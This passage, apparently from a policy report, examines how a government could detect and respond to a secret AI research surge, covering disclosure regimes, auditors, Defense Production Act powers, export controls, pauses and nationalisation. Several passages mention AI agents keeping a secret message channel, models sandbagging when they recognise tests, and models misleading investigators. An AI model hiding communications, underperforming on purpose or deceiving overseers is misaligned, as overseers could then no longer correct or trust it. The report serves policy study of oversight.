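| Stix and colleagues | Internal uses, tests and safeguards | Company oversight bodies, then government | Throughout internal use | The company, by agreement with officials | The board restricts the model; officials use emergency plans |
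| Ball and Kokotajlo | New capabilities, training goals, safety cases | The public | When a capability appears | The company | Public and political pressure |
| METR's May pilot | Internal models | METR, then the public | One round | Companies could withdraw unannounced | Publication only |
| Speed-up reports | Pace of progress and AI's part in it | Government, perhaps the public | Monthly or quarterly | Little to remove from one figure | Nothing, unless a law adds a duty |
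| Resident inspectors | Records, staff, models in use | A government agency | Continuously | The agency, before it publishes | Whatever powers the agency has |
| OpenAI leaders' limits | A score on agreed text | Other developers and an evaluator | At each limit | Little to remove from one score | The developer waits until it shows safeguards |

Only the inspectors would learn of a surge without waiting for the company to decide it was worth reporting. Almost every proposal is weak in the last column. A capability limit is the only one in which a bad result would by itself stop the work, and it depends on the least reliable measurement.

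### Theft and competition

Developers can fairly object that governments may fail to keep this information secure. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A central archive describing every developer's best unreleased model would be an obvious target, and thieves could use it to find out which company had the strongest model and target that company next.

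How serious this risk is depends on what the government holds. A speed-up figure is worth little to a thief, a description of a training method is worth a lot, and the weights are worth the most. None of these proposals requires officials to keep a copy of the weights. The investigators at OpenAI worked in the company's offices and could not run the prototype, yet they produced a detailed account of what its agents had done. Inspectors can also read records on site and take away only their conclusions. Kokotajlo has heard from security experts that China has probably penetrated the leading developers already. If so, keeping the US government uninformed does little to keep the secret from China.

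Competitors could also benefit from public reports. Anthropic gave this reason for removing evidence from METR's November assessment, and it is somewhat persuasive for details of methods and bottlenecks. Even without those details, an announcement that one company has doubled its pace might frighten the others into taking more risks. But rivals that know nothing may assume the worst, and regular figures from every developer would at least let them see when nobody was speeding up sharply.

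Keeping the government's own rules secret does a different kind of damage. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish the review framework and develop it openly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A government can easily fix this by publishing its procedures while keeping each company's results confidential.

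### Reasons not to look

A duty to disclose bad news can discourage a company from looking for it. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it has made, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to report. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins in 2026, and its lawyers might have advised a narrower search if each discovery had brought a fine.

American aviation offers a partial solution, in which a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential system within ten days can usually escape a penalty. AI law could likewise treat promptly reported incidents leniently and concealed ones harshly. Leniency would not be enough for speed-up or dangerous capabilities, because the company may never test for them. Those tests need a fixed schedule and an evaluator who can run them independently. A model that can tell when it is being tested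 might also do badly on purpose, as Agent-4 appears to do in *AI 2027*, and neither the company nor the inspector would necessarily notice.

### Captured auditors and officials with their own interests

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is a good one, because an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on the company for future access.

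After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors after at most seven years. Both rules suit AI poorly, because five years is longer than ChatGPT has existed and the field has too few qualified evaluators to rotate them often. A licensed verifier who reports to both the government and the company, as the FRONTIER Act would require, seems a better protection, because the company could not hide a finding by changing auditors.

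Public officials may be the harder problem, because an official who learns of a model that can break into foreign networks might rather use it than restrict it. Clayton, who chairs the task force, is the Director of National Intelligence, and the agencies he oversees have an obvious use for such a model. Some evidence already suggests that access gives officials influence over more than safety. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the June order was voluntary.

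Kokotajlo's argument about concentrated power applies fully here, since telling only the President's circle about a surge could replace one small group of insiders with another. Telling more people would help. Inspectors could see the records, bipartisan congressional committees could receive the full findings, and the public could get the main figures on a date that no official could change. Each added reader makes theft a little more likely, which is a reason to put fewer technical details in the reports that more people see. The risk of theft is a weaker reason to leave Congress out, since legislators can judge whether an agency is misusing a model without knowing how the developer trained it.

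## A government that discovers a surge already under way

Governments still depend mostly on developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, so officials could easily learn of a surge late. Suppose that on 1 May an employee tells the White House that a developer's research has been running at four times its normal pace since New Year, using models that nobody outside the company has used. By the worked case's figures, the developer started three months ahead of its nearest rival and is now 13 months ahead. For every week officials spend deciding what to do, the developer makes about as much progress as it would normally make in a month.

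### Briefings, testing and officials on site

The mildest step is to ask for a briefing. This requires no legal power, and few chief executives would refuse the President's advisers. But executives may not know the most important facts. In early July 2026, the OpenAI leaders who handled security incidents did not know that the company's agents had a secret message channel. Officials would also need to question the engineers and ask for dated records.

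If the company refused, the government could turn to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Biden administration used the DPA's information-gathering power to order AI companies to report on training, safety tests and model weights. Trump rescinded that order, but a new one could use the same power. The Biden order allowed 90 days to set up the reporting, and the surging developer would make a year's worth of normal progress in that time.

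Officials would also have to check that the DPA was in force. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Act had already lapsed in October and November 2025, as Taxpayers for Common Sense records, and the law firm Haynes Boone says agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse. In October 2026 the administration was still announcing energy projects under the Act, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but those projects use its spending powers, so they are weak evidence that its compulsory powers were still in force.

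Government testers could start within days if the developer cooperated. They would need the developer's engineers to run the model and get the best performance out of it. A model that recognised the test might also do badly on purpose. Testing isolated older copies, as the researchers do in one ending of *AI 2027*, makes deliberate underperformance harder to hide.

Officials have no general right to station themselves in a developer's offices. The Fourth Amendment normally requires consent, a warrant or a law that provides for inspection. A judge would want evidence of a crime before issuing a search warrant, and unusually fast research is not a crime. The quickest substitute is a government contract that makes access a condition of the work, but the developer has to want the contract. After a dispute in February 2026, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's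 models, which left the government with less business to withdraw if it later wanted something from the company.

### Security orders and the June precedent

Theft would now give a rival 13 months of progress at once, so officials might order stronger security. The fastest way to do so is through export controls, which the government first applied to a frontier model in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people using its hacking skills. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way round them, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Just after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's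 own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

Commerce could act this fast because its rules let it send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department had regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. A Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

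The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released" to them. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules already exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

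This objection is much weaker for an unreleased model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that export controls fit model weights best. The people with access to an unreleased model's weights are the developer's own staff, so an order barring foreign employees from the weights would be easier to defend than the June order was. It could also do harm, because some of those employees may be the ones who know how to secure the model or investigate its behaviour.

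Such an order would not slow the surge much, since American employees and the AI agents could carry on with the research. If officials copied the June order and also cut off customers, they might even speed up the surge, because the developer could run research on the chips that had served those customers.

### A pause or a cap on computing power

No federal law clearly lets officials order a company to stop research on its own computers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. But if "deployment" meant release, as it does in the state laws, that power would not cover the developer's internal models.

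The nearest existing power is again in the DPA. Title I lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence, and computing power is arguably a facility or a service. He might order a developer to use its chips for other work, such as defending government networks, which would limit its research without formally banning it. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must also first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A court might suspect that the real aim was to stop the research.

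The House bill to renew the DPA until 2031 would narrow Title I further. The President would still have to make the existing findings, and could use Title I only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. A president can declare a national emergency quickly, so this might not delay him much, but he would have to declare it publicly and so could not use Title I while keeping the surge secret.

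Emergency economic powers are a poorer fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with threats from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest, so it largely doesn't cover Americans doing research on American computers. It also exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's output, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The Supreme Court also recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly because judges distrust claims of vast power based on vague wording.

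A pause would probably begin with an agreement. The developer's staff would have to find every running copy, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its research prototype shows how easily they could miss one. If the developer rents its chips, officials could ask the cloud company to cut off its access. That step would not rely on the developer's staff or its models. R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Chips and power lines are physical, so a cap on computing power should be easier to enforce than a ban on using a model. But the cap would have to leave investigators enough computing power to test the models, and someone would have to preserve the weights.

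In this case, a two-month pause would shorten the lead only a little. The rival, with a speed-up of 1.5, would make three months of progress during the pause, and the gap would fall from 13 months to 10. Developers and some officials would object that a pause gives away the lead. That objection is much stronger if the rival has already stolen the newest model, because a pause that binds only one company would then put that company behind.

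### Partial control and the February threat

The government could also leave the company privately owned but decide what it does with its models. The Pentagon threatened something like this in February 2026. Anthropic's defence contract barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the DPA and to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

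Rozenshtein distinguishes three demands the government could make. Requiring a company to fill government orders for an existing product first is routine under the DPA. Requiring Anthropic to supply Claude without the contract's restrictions is contested, because the Pentagon could argue that this is the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could argue that it has never sold such a product. Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its refusals looks most like demanding a new product, and a court might also see it as forcing the company to express views it rejects.

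By default, the regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. A developer in a confined surge could refuse on that ground, because it has never supplied its unreleased model to anyone. The government might answer that the company already uses the model every day. The regulations also allow the Commerce Department to direct otherwise, so the developer could not count on winning.

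A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days. But a threat can work without reaching a court, and other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The threat failed against Anthropic, and by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA in favour of the supply-chain designation and the government-wide ban, according to Lawfare, which thought both had serious legal problems. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had warned that using the DPA against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

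Officials could also gain influence by buying shares in the developer. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes proposals for the government to take shares in AI companies. OpenAI had suggested one version, but Microsoft and Meta showed little interest. A large enough stake might give the government a board seat and insight into the company's internal work. But negotiating a stake takes months, so this option would be more useful before a surge than after one begins.

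### Nationalisation and the limits of federal power

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can mislead, since a state can control a developer in many ways without owning it. The President would almost certainly need Congress to authorise outright ownership. The Defense Production Act originally let him requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 without statutory authority, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. The surging developer would make more than seven months of normal progress in that time.

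The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay a fair price, and investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Even so, people in the industry took the possibility of nationalisation seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other executives that momentum was with those who wanted to nationalise the leading developers, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take equity in them through a tax paid in stock. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* bases its case for nationalisation on the companies' finances rather than on a surge.

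The practical objection to a takeover is that the government could lose what made the company valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading developer, imagines the government forcing Anthropic step by step to change its models. The work takes twice as long because people stop staying late and begin documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, many of them rich enough not to need the job, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors get scared, the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and security clearances divide the staff. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

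This story is invented, but the industry does depend on a few experts today. That dependence would be weaker in a surge, because if AI agents were doing most of the research, the state could lose many of the researchers and keep the surge going. It would then rely heavily on models it did not understand, and the people it would miss most would be those who could tell whether the models were trustworthy. jhallard treats the slowdown as a drawback, but officials might want it if they had stepped in because the research was going too fast.

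The June order started a wider debate about how much power Washington had. In Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026), Tyler Cowen, an economist who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, listed constraints on the government: it needs the companies to stay in business and ahead of China, it wants to use access to their models to gain influence abroad, and it could not run the companies well if it nationalised them. Cowen expected officials to take some precautions and then let the models return. The models did return, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, still called American AI policy a mess.

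Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described the dilemma as a choice between trusting companies with huge commercial incentives and letting governments make secretive decisions with little public approval. Just Security raised concerns about the secrecy of one-off orders, and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic argued that a rule against every narrow flaw would halt new releases across the industry.

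Much of the pressure that ended the June order would be absent in a confined surge. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and its withdrawal affected foreign businesses and a planned share sale. Nobody outside the developer would miss an unreleased model, so a pause would be politically easier. But with no outside users, few people would notice if officials quietly let the work resume or took the model for their own use.

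### Telling allies and the public

Officials could also share what they knew. Once they have the facts, the President can brief allies or make a public statement within hours, without the developer's cooperation. Information that a company gives in confidence under the DPA normally stays confidential unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. A statement that the research was running at four times its normal pace would reveal little about how the developer had sped it up.

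Disclosure cannot be undone, and it might push rivals into a race. But it brings in outside experts and makes it harder for a few officials to use the model in secret. Telling Congress first would be a reasonable compromise, because Congress would have to pass any law that gave the government more power.

The times below are judgements, based partly on what happened in 2026.

| Step | Main legal basis | How soon it could start | What it needs from inside |
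|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing and testing | Consent, or the DPA's information power | Days with consent, weeks or months without | Honest staff, and models that do not underperform on purpose |
| Officials on site | Consent or a contract | Days to weeks | Records and access to engineers |
| Security order | Export controls on weights | Hours | Security staff, some of them perhaps foreign |
| Pause or cap on computing power | Agreement, or the DPA's allocation power | Days to weeks, then probably a lawsuit | A full list of running models, unless a cloud company cuts the supply |
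| Partial control | DPA contracts or a purchase of shares | Weeks to months | Researchers willing to do the work |
| Nationalisation | A new law | Months or longer | Most of the key staff, or models that can replace them |
| Disclosure | The President's authority | Hours | Nothing more, once officials have the facts |

### What other governments could do

A rival state might act before the US government does. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each state would know this and hold back from making such a bid. The paper argues that this situation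 already exists to some degree, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by keeping data centres away from cities.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, doubt that the threat would be clear or effective enough. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, this proposal threatens a first strike against research, which is much harder to observe. A state that mistook ordinary research for a bid for dominance could start a war. A state might also respond to a cyberattack on its data centres with a more severe attack.

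A confined surge is a difficult case for the proposal. Satellites would show nothing unusual, so a rival would have to rely on spies inside the developer, and those spies might well prefer to steal the model. Sabotage that stopped all work for six weeks would reduce a 13-month lead by only about two months. To achieve more, the rival would have to destroy the weights and every backup, or keep attacking.

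An ally without a leading developer of its own has fewer choices, and the June order showed how dependent such countries are. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order covered British citizens like all other foreigners. Herrera and Nolan also report that Washington approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that could use Mythos, and that Anthropic cut off a foreign telecommunications company at officials' request.

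Such an ally could ask Washington for a briefing and offer something in return, such as intelligence or skilled testers. If the developer ran some of its models in the ally's data centres, the ally could demand to inspect them or threaten to cut the power. The Netherlands can block exports of the machines that make advanced chips, but a block would affect only chips made months or years later, so it would not stop a surge on existing ones. The European Commission could demand information and threaten fines, though the developer would dispute that the AI Act covered its model. An ally's most dependable step is to start repairing its own networks as soon as it suspects that someone has a much better hacking model.

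### Exercises

Officials can practise these decisions in advance. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, players take the parts of the American and Chinese governments, the heads of AI companies and the AI systems. Each turn, they say what they would do and a facilitator decides what happens. The sessions helped shape *AI 2027*, a scenario in which officials prepare more for Chinese theft than for an AI that escapes. The players' choices are evidence of how people behave under pressure, but the results depend heavily on the facilitator's view of what the AI can do.

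In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants act as the President's senior advisers after a crisis has begun. One exercise, Robot Insurgency, opens with damaging cyberattacks, and the players have to respond before they know whether a foreign state or an AI acting on its own is responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on who was responsible. Officials who discovered a surge might instead have only a disputed estimate of how fast a company was working, without an attack or a victim.

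Anthropic has proposed an exercise closer to this situation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the company's institute has a research agenda that includes how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. No drill has been scheduled so far. A useful one would record, for example, how many hours the company took to list every running model, who had the authority to stop them, and whether officials could confirm that they had stopped. Jack Clark, who heads the institute, also thinks rival countries will need ways to talk to each other, like the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

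### Whether to act on weak evidence

The best argument for acting early is that waiting for proof is unusually risky. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated. If officials ordered a similar study and the surge continued, the developer would make about ten months of progress at its normal pace before the study was finished. By then its models might be able to mislead the investigators. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people survive only in the ending where the oversight committee acts on inconclusive evidence.

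The June order is the best evidence for the other side. Officials acted within a day on a flaw that Anthropic said other companies' models could match, and withdrew the order less than three weeks later. The effect on cooperation may last longer. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable, and Amazon had reported a problem it found. A company that saw this might show officials less next time, and in a confined surge officials would depend on such voluntary disclosure. A false alarm would also make it harder to act on the next warning.

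State control is also dangerous, because a government that takes over a surge gains a very powerful AI workforce that answers to a few people. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If the same officials had controlled an unreleased model, they could have removed those limits without asking anyone. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the June order as vindication in his earlier quarrel with the company, which made it harder to believe that safety was the only motive.

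These arguments are stronger for some steps than for others. Demanding records, running a round of tests or halting the training of successors for two weeks does fairly little harm if the alarm is false, and officials can reverse it. Weak evidence is enough for such steps, as long as the halt ends automatically unless a court or Congress extends it. Forced retraining and state ownership are much harder to reverse, and they give the government the capability it was supposed to contain. They should require much stronger evidence and a law passed for the purpose. Congress could write that law before any surge begins, while AI is still advancing slowly enough to allow a month of debate.
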